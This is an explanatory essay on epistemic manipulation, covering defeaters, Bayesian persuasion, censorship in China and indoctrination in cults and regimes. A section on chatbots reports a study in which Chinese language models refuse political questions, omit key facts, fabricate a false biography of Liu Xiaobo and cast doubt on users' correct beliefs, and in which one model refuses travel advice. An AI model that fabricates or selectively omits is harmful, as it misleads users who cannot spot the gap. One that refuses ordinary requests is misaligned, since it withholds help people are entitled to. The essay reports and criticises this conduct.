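# Epistemic manipulation: how one agent controls another's response to evidence

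## Evidence, reasons and what it means to respond to them

Epistemic manipulation is a way of controlling what another person believes. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief. The manipulator influences either the evidence that reaches the person or how the person interprets it. The best-known cases come from dictatorships and cults, though parents and advertisers can do it too.

Suppose a citizen of a dictatorship thinks well of its leader, and someone prints a pamphlet accusing him of corruption. The regime can censor the pamphlet so that she never sees it. Or it can ensure that she keeps her opinion even after reading the whole pamphlet, because her school, her neighbours and the newspapers long ago gave her reasons to dismiss such pamphlets. The case is adapted from Raimondi's *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination* (2021), which builds on the work of the philosopher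 Gideon Yaffe to argue that a regime that has indoctrinated people well has little need of censorship.

### Evidence, credence and testimony

Evidence is anything that can make a difference to what a person is justified in believing, and "reason to believe" means more or less the same thing. If a colleague walks in with a dripping umbrella, that is evidence of rain. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) lists sense impressions, known propositions and current mental states among the candidates, none of which is a physical object. A person deciding what to believe faces the same problem whichever candidate is right.

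Beliefs vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this strength credence, so someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences range from 0, certainty that a claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true.

Responsiveness to evidence is the disposition to change one's credence when the evidence warrants it, in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Kelp gives an example in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*. A fan has held tickets for months and has checked the date three times. As she is leaving the house, she gets a message saying that a band member is ill and the show is off. If she is responsive, her credence that the show will happen tonight drops sharply. If she sets off for the venue as confident as before, she has failed to respond. She would also have failed, by overreacting,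 if she had given up on the show a week earlier because a stranger on the bus had a bad feeling about it.

A person can be responsive to evidence and still be wrong. Suppose somebody sent the cancellation message by mistake and the band plays as planned. The fan who stayed at home missed the concert but did nothing unreasonable. Similarly, a regime can give a responsive citizen false beliefs by feeding her misleading evidence, without damaging her judgement.

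A person can also have a disposition without exercising it. Flores argues in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* that believing something requires the capacity to update that belief rationally on the evidence. If that is correct, even the leader's most devoted follower still has this capacity, and the regime controls whether and how she exercises it.

Much of anyone's evidence is testimony, which includes anything one person tells another, not only statements in court, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* points out. If a friend who follows sport closely says that the home team won last night, her listener is plainly justified in believing it. If a stranger says the same thing, the justification is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute over such cases. Reductionists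 hold that a listener needs positive grounds for thinking the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe what people say until a reason for doubt turns up. The pamphlet is more like the stranger's report than the friend's, since the citizen has probably never heard of whoever wrote it. But both camps agree that a good enough reason for doubt removes the justification if it is left unanswered, and a regime can supply many reasons for doubt.

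### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

Philosophers call such a reason a defeater, which is further information that removes some or all of a belief's support. John Pollock, whose work most of this discussion starts from, distinguished two kinds of defeater, and the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates them with a man who introduces himself as Fritz.

Suppose the man's new acquaintance later learns that the man is a pathological liar. His word now gives little support to the claim that his name is Fritz, though nothing suggests that it is anything else. This is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the link between the evidence and the conclusion. In Kelp's example, someone sees a surface that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The surface may well be red, but its appearance no longer settles the matter. If a trustworthy third person instead says the man's name is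 Leopold, that is a rebutting defeater, which directly supports the opposite conclusion. Kelp's detective meets one when a suspect whose fingerprints are on the weapon turns out to have been on camera somewhere else.

The regime could rebut the pamphlet's charge by publishing accounts that show where the leader's money came from. Or it could undercut the pamphlet by telling the citizen that its writers are enemies of the country who would print such things about any leader, honest or not. Undercutting takes much less work, because the regime doesn't have to address each accusation and can reuse the same answer for the next pamphlet.

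One defeater can defeat another. If we learn that Fritz's sworn enemy invented the story about his lying, we can trust Fritz's word again. In principle these layers can go on indefinitely, which is one reason careful people lose track of them.

Kelp agrees with most philosophers that a defeater can take away a person's justification even if it is false. If somebody lies about the red lamp, a viewer who has no reason to suspect the lie still loses her justification for believing that the surface is red. Harris argues in *Epistemic Domination* that people who control the evidence available to others can therefore manufacture defeaters by making misleading statements or fabricating documents. They can thus take away a justified belief, or knowledge, that someone would otherwise have kept.

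### Bayes' rule and the pamphlet

How far should the pamphlet move the citizen? Bayes' rule gives an answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse at odds of 7 to 5 to win has a 7/12 chance of winning. In its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the rule is:

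odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The citizen starts with a credence of 0.2 that the leader is corrupt. Her odds are therefore 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. If he is corrupt, she thinks, there is a 0.9 probability that a pamphlet like this one will turn up. If he is not corrupt, it depends on whether he has enemies plotting against him. Plotters would very likely put out such a pamphlet anyway, with probability 0.9. Without plotters the probability is only 0.1, to allow for honest mistakes and cranks. She puts the probability of a plot at 0.25. For an honest leader, then, the overall probability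 of the pamphlet is

(0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. The pamphlet has more than doubled her credence, but she still thinks the leader is slightly more likely to be honest than not, which seems about right for an anonymous pamphlet.

The arithmetic is easier to see with 100 leaders about whom she knows equally little. Twenty are corrupt, and 18 of them are the subject of a pamphlet. Of the 80 honest leaders, 20 have plotters against them, and 18 of those are the subject of a pamphlet, as are 6 of the 60 without plotters. That makes 42 leaders with pamphlets, of whom 18, or a proportion of 0.43, are corrupt. The online tutorial *introduction to bayes rule odds form* gets the same 18 in 42 with a medical test that detects 90% of the sick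 and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy, in a group where a fifth are sick.

Hardly anyone has numbers like these in mind, and supporters and critics of the Bayesian approach still disagree about how much that matters. The numbers are useful here because they show how each of her beliefs affects her credence. Of the 24 honest leaders with pamphlets against them, 18 were targeted by plotters, so her belief about plots is the main reason her credence stays down, even though she may never have thought about it.

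### Withholding the pamphlet or changing how she reads it

In this model, the censor controls information by deciding whether the pamphlet reaches her, while the regime's other method controls her response by changing the probabilities she uses to interpret it.

If the censor succeeds, her credence stays at 0.2. (If she expected to hear of any corruption and didn't know about the censor, she would take the silence as evidence in the leader's favour.) The censor leaves her way of weighing evidence unchanged, and in fact depends on it. Raimondi observes that withholding information works because people respond to the information they do have in an ordinary, predictable way. The method's weakness is that a pamphlet the censor misses is still just as strong as evidence. Suppose the censor seizes half of the pamphlets, whether or not the charges are true. Both probabilities halve, from 0.9 and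 0.3 to 0.45 and 0.15, so the ratio is still 3. A citizen who finds one of the surviving copies should move to 0.43, exactly as before.

Supplying information also leaves the way a person responds to evidence unchanged. If the regime fills the newspapers with stories of the leader's modest habits, her starting credence in corruption might drop from 0.2 to 0.05. The pamphlet would then raise her credence only to about 0.14, but it would still triple her odds, because the stories have not changed her view of pamphlets.

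An agent who controls her response to evidence changes the ratio itself. The obvious way to do this is to change her belief about plots. The table shows how the same pamphlet affects citizens who all start at 0.2 and differ only in that belief.

| Believed probability of a plot, if the leader is honest | Probability of the pamphlet, if the leader is honest | Likelihood ratio | Credence in corruption after reading |
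|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |

The citizen in the bottom row can read the whole pamphlet, but the regime has no reason to fear her. She expects a pamphlet whether the leader is corrupt or honest, so its arrival doesn't help her tell which he is. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, notes that people with different background knowledge will properly draw different inferences from the same piece of evidence. A regime that controls responses exploits this by choosing the background knowledge that will lead citizens to the inference it wants.

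The two methods overlap somewhat, since telling the citizen about a plot also gives her information. It counts as control of responses because it changes how she will judge other people's testimony about the leader, including testimony that nobody has given yet. Stories about the leader's habits instead change what she thinks of him.

Either method can be manipulation, which philosophers usually place between rational persuasion and coercion. A doctor who wants a patient to take a drug can explain what it does, which is rational persuasion, or force him to take it, which is coercion. If she instead lets him see how upset she will be if he refuses, she is doing something in between. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason,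 as trickery or as pressure, and finds awkward cases for all of them. For example, defining it as trickery leaves out a teenager who openly nags for a new phone, and defining it as pressure leaves out clever misdirection. Massimo Renzo's account fits the citizen's case best. He thinks that manipulators use people's ability to reason to spoil their response to the reasons they have. Renzo is writing about reasons for action, but the idea also applies to belief.

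### What counts as responding well

Given what she believes, the citizen who is certain of the plot is right to treat the pamphlet as worthless evidence and stay at 0.2. Bayes' rule governs how her probabilities should fit together and change, but not where she got them. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent set of starting credences, so for them, whether something is evidence depends on who is assessing it. On a strictly subjective view, it is therefore hard to say what the regime has done to her judgement. Objective Bayesians ask for more, for instance that a person spread her credence evenly over the possibilities unless she has a reason not to.

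Raimondi answers that people ought to base their beliefs on the relevant evidence they have, and that the regime's followers break this rule by dismissing the pamphlet without higher-order justification. That seems too quick for a citizen who has heard about the plotters from every teacher she ever had, because testimony is evidence, and a false defeater still defeats justification. Offering someone a rival explanation is also not always a trick. Before Darwin, the way organisms suit their surroundings looked like strong support for a designer. Once he offered a second explanation, the same facts plausibly supported a designer less, even for people who did not prefer his theory.

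A better test is whether her belief in the plot responds to evidence. Suppose she sees evidence that the alleged plotters meet only to play chess. If her credence in the plot falls, the regime has misinformed her, but she still responds to evidence, and the next pamphlet will count for more. If she concludes that they must be hiding the plot unusually well, her belief no longer responds to evidence about it, and more pamphlets won't help.

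## Controlling what evidence a person sees

One party has what Harris calls epistemic domination over another when it can control what evidence reaches the other and the other cannot do the same in return. The domination exists even if the stronger party never uses this ability. For example, a censor who can seize any pamphlet has power over citizens even in a year when nobody prints one.

### Parents, teachers and regimes

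Parents are Harris's main example. They choose their child's school and often her church, they decide which books and websites come into the house, and the child believes most of what they tell her. Teachers have a weaker version of the same power, over fewer subjects and for less time. Harris notes in *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA) that parents' power fades as the child grows up. Most of this control is good for the child, since young children need someone to keep bad information away from them. Harris calls domination "malignant" only when it aims to keep people from knowledge or justified belief.

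The control has to be mostly one-way. If a husband and wife each depend on the other for news, either could mislead the other, but neither dominates. They have a motive to cooperate, because each can help or harm the other. A husband who wants to deceive his wife also has to plan it partly with information she gave him. The citizen has no such protection, because the leader can speak to her on television every night and she has no way of answering him.

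People can pass on domination without meaning any harm. A cult leader may lie to adult members, who believe the lies and teach them to their children.

The simplest way to control someone's evidence is to tell her things. Another is to restrict her other sources by blocking websites, banning newspapers or making some kinds of speech a crime. If relevant voices are missing but nobody has discredited them, the result is an epistemic bubble, which can also form by accident. A third way is to fabricate evidence, such as forged documents, deepfake videos or the half-eaten biscuit a parent leaves out as proof of Santa's visit. The last is to show her only true material, selected to mislead, as an edited video can do even when every frame is genuine.

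### Leaving things out of an argument

Selecting true material is the hardest of these to condemn, because everybody does it. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses an argument about abortion between Bob and Anna, who is strongly pro-choice. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view. She thinks he would be wrong to, so she never mentions them.

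Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something. She sincerely believes that it is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it. She deliberately withholds that information because she fears it would mislead him. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

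Anna could reply that she gave a willing listener good reasons for a true conclusion. Breakey answers that Bob didn't agree to what she did. He presumably wanted to make up his mind on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and she was removing that evidence. Her method also works only if he doesn't know about it.

The last of the five conditions excludes a lot of ordinary persuasion. Buyers don't expect a salesman to list the faults of his product. Courts tell jurors that the rules keep some evidence from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. A speaker with ten minutes may fairly use them for her best points, although that excuse no longer works in a long conversation. Hiding an awkward fact in the small print still counts as suppressing it. The condition matters because a listener who knows he is hearing one side can look for the other, or ask why the speaker is keeping quiet.

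### What a listener can infer from silence

Suppose inspectors grade restaurants from 1 to 5 for hygiene, with equal numbers at each grade, and each restaurant can choose whether to put its grade in the window. Customers might at first assume that a restaurant showing no grade is average, a 3. The 4s and 5s would then do better by showing their grades. That leaves the 1s, 2s and 3s, whose average is 2, so the 3s now have a reason to show theirs. The average of the rest drops to 1.5, so the 2s show theirs too. In the end only the 1s hide their grade, and customers know that a restaurant showing no grade is a 1.

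Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. If the argument always held, withholding evidence would be pointless, because a receiver who knew the evidence could have been shown would infer the worst.

The argument needs customers to know that every restaurant has a grade, and it needs grades to be cheap to show and impossible to fake. It weakens quickly if the first of these fails. Suppose there are 100 restaurants, and inspectors have visited only half of them, ten at each grade. The other 50 are just as clean on average, but they have nothing to show. Now the 1s and 2s can hide among them. The average quality behind an empty window is

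(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 = 180 / 70, or about 2.6

The 3s still gain by showing their grade and the 2s still gain by hiding it, so nothing changes. Customers who reason perfectly will treat the dirtiest restaurant in town as only slightly below average.

The citizen is usually in a worse position than these customers, because she may not know that there was anything to show. Of the 100 leaders in the earlier example, 2 corrupt ones and 56 honest ones have no pamphlet against them. A citizen who has seen no pamphlet and doesn't know about the censor should therefore lower her credence in corruption from 0.2 to 2/58, or about 0.03. If she knows that a censor takes every pamphlet, true or false, she should stay at 0.2, because she would see none whether or not the leader was corrupt. A secret censor therefore helps the regime both by removing the bad news and by making its absence reassuring.

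Even people who know that someone is withholding information often fail to draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which senders could choose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on how they were doing. Senders decided how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were right on average. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

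People can also be too suspicious of those who control their evidence. Scientists control most of the evidence the public has about their fields, and Harris points out that climate sceptics often justify their doubts by suggesting that researchers manipulate the data. He thinks it would help if scientists were more open and stressed that they have competing interests, since a conspiracy would require them all to want the same thing.

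### The prosecutor's investigation

Even a perfectly rational receiver is not safe from someone who controls her evidence, although unravelling suggests she is. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

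With no evidence, the judge acquits everybody. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, and the best one for him incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and the investigation incriminates them all. Of the 70 innocent, it incriminates 30 and clears 40. The judge therefore sees 60 incriminating reports, and half of them concern guilty people. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt start at 3/7, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 3/7, and the odds afterwards are

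3/7 × 7/3 = 1

The probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, just enough to convict. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants without making any mistake in her reasoning.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

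The last column shows that the judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions, because the judge convicts only if at least half of the people she convicts are guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. Bayes' rule requires her credence in guilt to average 0.3, where it started, and his investigation satisfies this by leaving it at 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40. Suspicion too weak to make her convict is no use to him, so he arranges for her to be certain of innocence whenever she acquits.

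All this depends on commitment. The prosecutor has to choose the investigation before he knows what it will find, the judge has to know which one he chose, and the prosecutor has to report the result honestly even when it clears the defendant. In the example, the law forces him to. If he could announce "guilty" whatever the result, the judge would learn nothing from the announcement and would acquit everybody, so being unable to lie helps the prosecutor.

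The prosecutor can still get 60 convictions when he is only partly committed to reporting what the investigation finds. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank whose report is sometimes official and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, while the firm reading it cannot tell which. Suppose the prosecutor can likewise rewrite the report in one case in five, without the judge knowing which, and always makes it incriminating. This incriminates 14 of the 70 innocent defendants. If he orders a somewhat more accurate investigation, one that wrongly incriminates only 16 of the other 56, the total is still 30 and the judge still convicts 60 people. But if he can rewrite more than three reports in seven, he incriminates more than 30 innocent people even when the investigation never makes an error. The judge should then ignore every report and convict no one.

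Kamenica (2019) defines this kind of persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information to people who understand where it comes from and react to it rationally. The judge knows what the prosecutor is doing, so she does not meet Breakey's definition of a manipulated person, but he still controls her verdicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to a lobbying group that chooses which studies to fund to sway a politician, who could read every one of those studies in full.

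### Free internet access in Beijing

These models assume that people take in whatever evidence is available. China provides a test of this assumption. In the mid-2010s, software that bypassed the Great Firewall, the country's system for blocking foreign websites, was free or cost up to $25 a month, but only about 3% of internet users regularly paid for it.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students software for bypassing censorship and tracked what they did. The figures here come from their 2018 draft. They recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, set aside the 331 who already used such software, and randomly assigned the rest. Two thirds received 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. Chen and Yang also encouraged two thirds of each group, with or without access, to read foreign news for the first four months. For two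 months they sent newsletters describing foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from the domestic press. Over the next two they gave four short quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students given access activated it, whereas 86% of a comparison group given a free account with a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Students who had access but no encouragement spent almost no time on foreign news, and fewer than 5% of the active users among them visited foreign news sites regularly.

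The newsletters did not affect this either, but the quizzes did. Students who had switched on their access began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*. After the encouragement and payments ended, students who had received them still averaged 3.4 minutes a week more on the paper than students with access alone, including those who never switched it on. By comparison, paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on the site. The students also read more when there was more to find out, and their reading time rose by 157% in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth. About 23% of them paid to keep their access when the free period ended.

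The students' reading taught them more about events that the domestic press had left out, lowered their expectations of economic growth, and made them more sceptical of the government. Ranked across all of these measures, the median student who received both access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th by the end of the study.

Chen and Yang conclude that the students had not been reading uncensored news because they underestimated its value, and they point out that trust in foreign outlets rose once students had used them. Fear is an unlikely explanation, because $2.50 was enough to overcome it. Ignorance that the sites existed is also unlikely, because the newsletters told students about them and the students still did not read them. Nor were the students devoted followers of the government, since about 69% did not say before the experiment that they completely trusted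 it.

This makes it harder to separate controlling information from controlling responses. A person who expects a newspaper to tell her nothing useful has no reason to open it, and the citizen who is certain of a plot has no reason to pick up a pamphlet that she knows won't change her mind. Anyone who shapes a person's opinion of a source can therefore keep its evidence from her without censoring it. Yet the students seem to have responded to the news itself in a healthy way, because their beliefs changed once they read it, though they had been mistaken about where to look.

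It is less clear who caused the mistake. Chen and Yang think the regime fosters an environment in which people do not ask for such information. But many people in free countries never read foreign newspapers either, and the experiment had no comparison group of similar students who grew up without censorship. It also covered students at elite universities, about a quarter of whom left the study before the last survey. The best-supported finding is that lack of access and lack of demand are separate obstacles. As Yang told the American Economic Association, people had long treated censorship as a matter of supply alone.

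A government's firewall can limit what most people see even if some can get around it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts describes China's system as porous censorship, which relies more on inconvenience and distraction than on outright prohibition. Slow connections put off people who are only mildly curious. Ordinary users face few explicit restrictions, because the authorities concentrate on the companies and publishers that supply information. Businesses that need foreign websites can still use them.

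Porous censorship also avoids drawing attention. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, demand for bypass software jumped, and many people who installed it went on to visit other blocked sites for the first time. When the authorities blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, some of the students in Chen and Yang's experiment noticed and spent much more time reading it. People infer from a sudden ban that there is something to find, and unravelling depends on that inference. They are less likely to draw it from a page that takes forty seconds to load, because that looks like a bad connection.

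### Chatbots that refuse or leave things out

Chatbots now answer many questions that people used to type into a search engine, so whoever controls the answers controls a good deal of the evidence people see. China has regulated chatbots since August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules also ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. According to the think tank CEIAS, 611 services had registered by November 2025.

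In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu measured what language models, the programs behind chatbots, leave out of their answers. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them about protests, dissidents and other subjects that the Chinese government is known to censor. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

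BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The difference in accuracy was less consistent. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models that Pan and Xu tested for accuracy.

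The wrong answers took different forms, which the totals don't show. One Chinese model answered selectively when asked about internet censorship. It did not mention the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Another answer was a fabrication, describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A third disputed the question in an attempt to cast doubt on what the user already believed, replying that no official information showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist.

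Pan and Xu made two comparisons to test whether the cause is censorship or the Chinese models simply know less about these subjects. If the training text were the whole explanation, the models should have done much better in English, but refusals fell by far less than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were generally weaker or more cautious, they should have refused harmless questions too, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, also refused least, though its academic origins might explain that. These results make deliberate restriction the most likely main cause, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that the study does not prove it. The study tested models from 2023 and early 2025, so its percentages may not describe current ones.

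Training text can still carry censorship abroad without anyone intending it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper in *Nature* that looked for the influence of Chinese media in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models. That work and related evidence suggest that China's information controls may affect models built elsewhere, though they do not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any American company's model. A developer in California could pass on a censor's omissions much as the cult members pass on their leader's lies.

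An outright refusal is the least harmful of these failures for the user, because she can see that something is missing and look elsewhere. A smooth answer that omits the important fact gives her no such signal. Pan and Xu expect the harm to mainly affect people who know little about the subject, since someone who already knows who Liu Xiaobo was will not mistake him for a Japanese scientist. Sometimes users may not realise that they have touched on politics. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

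### What one leak can do

People whose evidence has been controlled can still recover when they get better evidence, because their way of weighing it is sound. Suppose the judge in the prosecutor's case gets the results of a DNA test that the prosecutor did not order. The test matches every guilty defendant and only one in thirty innocent people. Of the 60 people the prosecutor's investigation incriminated, the judge now convicts only the 31 who match, 30 of whom are guilty.

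Real leaks have smaller effects. The Beijing students moved only eight percentiles and did not spread the news very far. When one student was reading foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this is too little to inform the whole student body if only a few students read foreign news, but would be enough if every student received both access and encouragement.

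A leak that reveals the censorship can still change a person's belief by more than the evidence it contains would alone. The citizen who had heard nothing and did not know about the censor was at 0.03. Suppose a pamphlet reaches her along with the news that the regime has been seizing the others, true and false alike. She should stop counting the earlier silence in the leader's favour, which returns her to 0.2, and the pamphlet then raises her to 0.43. She will also have no reason to find later silence reassuring.

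## Controlling how a person responds to reasons

Leaked information helps a person much less if their way of weighing evidence has changed. Gideon Yaffe's essay *Indoctrination, Coercion and Freedom of Will* (2003) describes how one person can cause such a change in another, and how doing so differs from making a threat.

### Koresh and the bank robber

Yaffe's example is David Koresh, the leader of a religious sect in Texas. Koresh's followers pick out a woman and get her to come to his compound, and by the end of a weekend "seminar" she believes he is the messiah. Later he asks her for money. She thinks it over carefully and gives it to him, since a request from the messiah would be an excellent reason to give. Nobody forces her, and she acts sensibly given what she believes, but there is plainly something wrong with how Koresh gets the money.

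An armed robber who tells a bank employee to open the safe also gives her a reason to do what he wants. She responds as almost anyone would, and he is counting on that. Yaffe calls this coercion, because the robber changes which reasons the employee has and leaves alone the way she responds to reasons. Koresh changes the way the woman responds. Before the weekend, his wanting money was no concern of hers, and afterwards it was a reason to write a cheque. Yaffe calls this indoctrination. (He counts both as manipulation, which is a wider use of the word than most philosophers make.)

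Koresh altered the woman's pattern of response to reasons. According to Yaffe, this pattern consists partly of her beliefs about which facts are reasons for which actions, and partly of the desires and feelings that move her to act on those beliefs.

Many things besides manipulators change people's patterns, such as having a child or fighting in a war. Yaffe therefore adds a second element to his account, which is that the manipulator tracks the victim's pattern and corrects it whenever it drifts. He explains this with two people called Manipulated and Unlucky. Koresh has indoctrinated Manipulated. Unlucky makes her decisions by reading tea leaves, and she happens to read in them that Koresh is trustworthy. Both donate when he asks. By the next time he asks, Unlucky may have lost her faith in tea leaves, and nobody will try to restore it. But if Manipulated starts to have doubts, Koresh will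 bring her back.

Yaffe thinks this is why manipulation takes away freedom in a way that bad luck does not. He says the manipulator limits his victim's options. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, mostly agrees, but objects that an option is something a person can choose, and people don't usually choose what will move them. He accepts that the less likely the manipulator has made it that his victim will come to think differently, the more she is subject to his will. On his account, it also matters how strongly she would reject what the manipulator is doing if she knew about it, which is why a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not under the hypnotist's control in any worrying sense. The specificity of the plan matters too. A man who manipulates his wife into staying in her room controls her more than one who manipulates her into staying in the country.

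This kind of control is not much like brainwashing in films. Yaffe says that victims of indoctrination generally have as much of a rationale for their choices as they had before. Raimondi rejects the comparison with Pavlov's dogs, which learned to expect food at the sound of a bell, because that kind of conditioning needs a lot of repetition, whereas a cult may change its practices all the time. She adds that an indoctrinator may even want to develop his followers' minds, because developed minds are useful to him.

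### How the regime answers the pamphlet

A regime with millions of citizens cannot watch all of them the way Koresh could watch everyone in his compound, so it needs people who will correct themselves. Raimondi's development of Yaffe's account explains how a regime gets people to do this.

She argues that censorship is much closer to what the robber does, and that it cannot be the core of indoctrination because some indoctrinated people have never had anything withheld from them.

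In her version of the story, the average citizen treats whatever the leader says as a reason to admire him. The pamphlet probably won't change the citizen's opinion of him overnight, but it might lead her to start checking the claims in his speeches. For the regime, that would be worse than losing one admirer, because she would keep checking long after she had forgotten the pamphlet.

So the regime supplies counter-reasons, which are considerations meant to make her discount or reinterpret the evidence. Her parish and youth centre are full of people ready to explain why the pamphlet is nothing to worry about. What she learned years ago works even when she is alone with the pamphlet and nobody knows she has it. (A warning of that kind, given before the contrary testimony arrives, is evidential preemption.)

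Raimondi then imagines a brother and sister, both devoted to the leader, who get a copy of the pamphlet. The brother opens it reluctantly, skims it and throws it away. He thinks the leader's achievements are so well known that anyone who denies them is lying or has no common sense. His sister reads every word, outraged and fascinated. When she reads that many of their countrymen feel oppressed, she thinks those are the people who most need discipline. When she reads that the government has failed to solve some old problems, she thinks how hard it must be to govern such an ungrateful nation. When she reads about an abuse of power, she is grateful for a strong leader. By the end she is surer than ever that the leader is a hero and a saint.

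Both siblings explain away whatever might have changed their minds, and Raimondi considers this the defect that all indoctrinated people share. But an outsider would notice the brother's indoctrination much more easily, because the sister knows the pamphlet well and enjoys discussing it. Anyone who judged open-mindedness by how much opposing material people read would consider her very open-minded.

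### Failed plans and dead leaders

Several kinds of indoctrination seem not to serve the manipulator, which challenges the claim that indoctrination serves him. Raimondi answers that the manipulator instils a way of reasoning that tends to benefit him but, like a gambler, he cannot control where it leads.

One of Raimondi's cases is a church whose leaders teach their followers to strive for purity. At first the followers perform the cleansing rituals and avoid bad influences, as the leaders intended. Then they begin to ask whether the rituals work as well as they might, and whether the leaders are very pure themselves. Eventually they leave and found a purer church. Raimondi says that the leaders did indoctrinate them, and that the reasoning that once kept the followers obedient later led them to leave.

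When a group does the indoctrinating and no single member gains, Raimondi counts the organisation as the beneficiary. That is easy to accept for a church or a political party. She treats online forums for men who hate women differently. Their members keep one another in line and explain away contrary evidence just as the siblings do, but she thinks nobody is indoctrinating them because nobody there has formal authority. This is one of the weaker parts of her account, because Koresh had no formal authority over a woman who had come for the weekend and was still able to indoctrinate her.

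If the manipulator dies and a successor takes over, the indoctrination continues. If nobody takes over, Raimondi says that the follower *has been* indoctrinated but no longer *is being* indoctrinated, and that her way of reasoning has become part of her culture, which she may pass on to her children. Raimondi reaches the same conclusion when a living manipulator changes his goals and stops correcting his followers.

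This makes sense as an account of what the manipulator is doing, because a dead man cannot control anyone. It is less helpful about the follower, who will throw away a pamphlet the morning after his funeral just as she would have the day before. His death has not changed how she responds to evidence, and we have to look at that response to know whether evidence can still change her mind.

### Beliefs that forbid doubt

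Chris Ranalli's account of indoctrination leaves out the manipulator's agenda. *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022) defines indoctrination as instilling closed-minded belief by means of "epistemically insulating content", which includes the idea that it is morally or intellectually wrong to give serious critical thought to the alternatives. For example, the claim "The leader is a great man" becomes insulating when someone adds "and only a traitor or a fool would wonder about it". Big Think's *the philosophy of indoctrination and how to fix it* explains that Ranalli is interested in how a belief is sealed off from the world, as well as in what the belief is.

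Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. The brother fits this definition well. It is harder to say whether his sister does, since she thought about every line of the pamphlet. Ranalli would have to say that she never seriously considered that the leader might be a criminal, which seems true.

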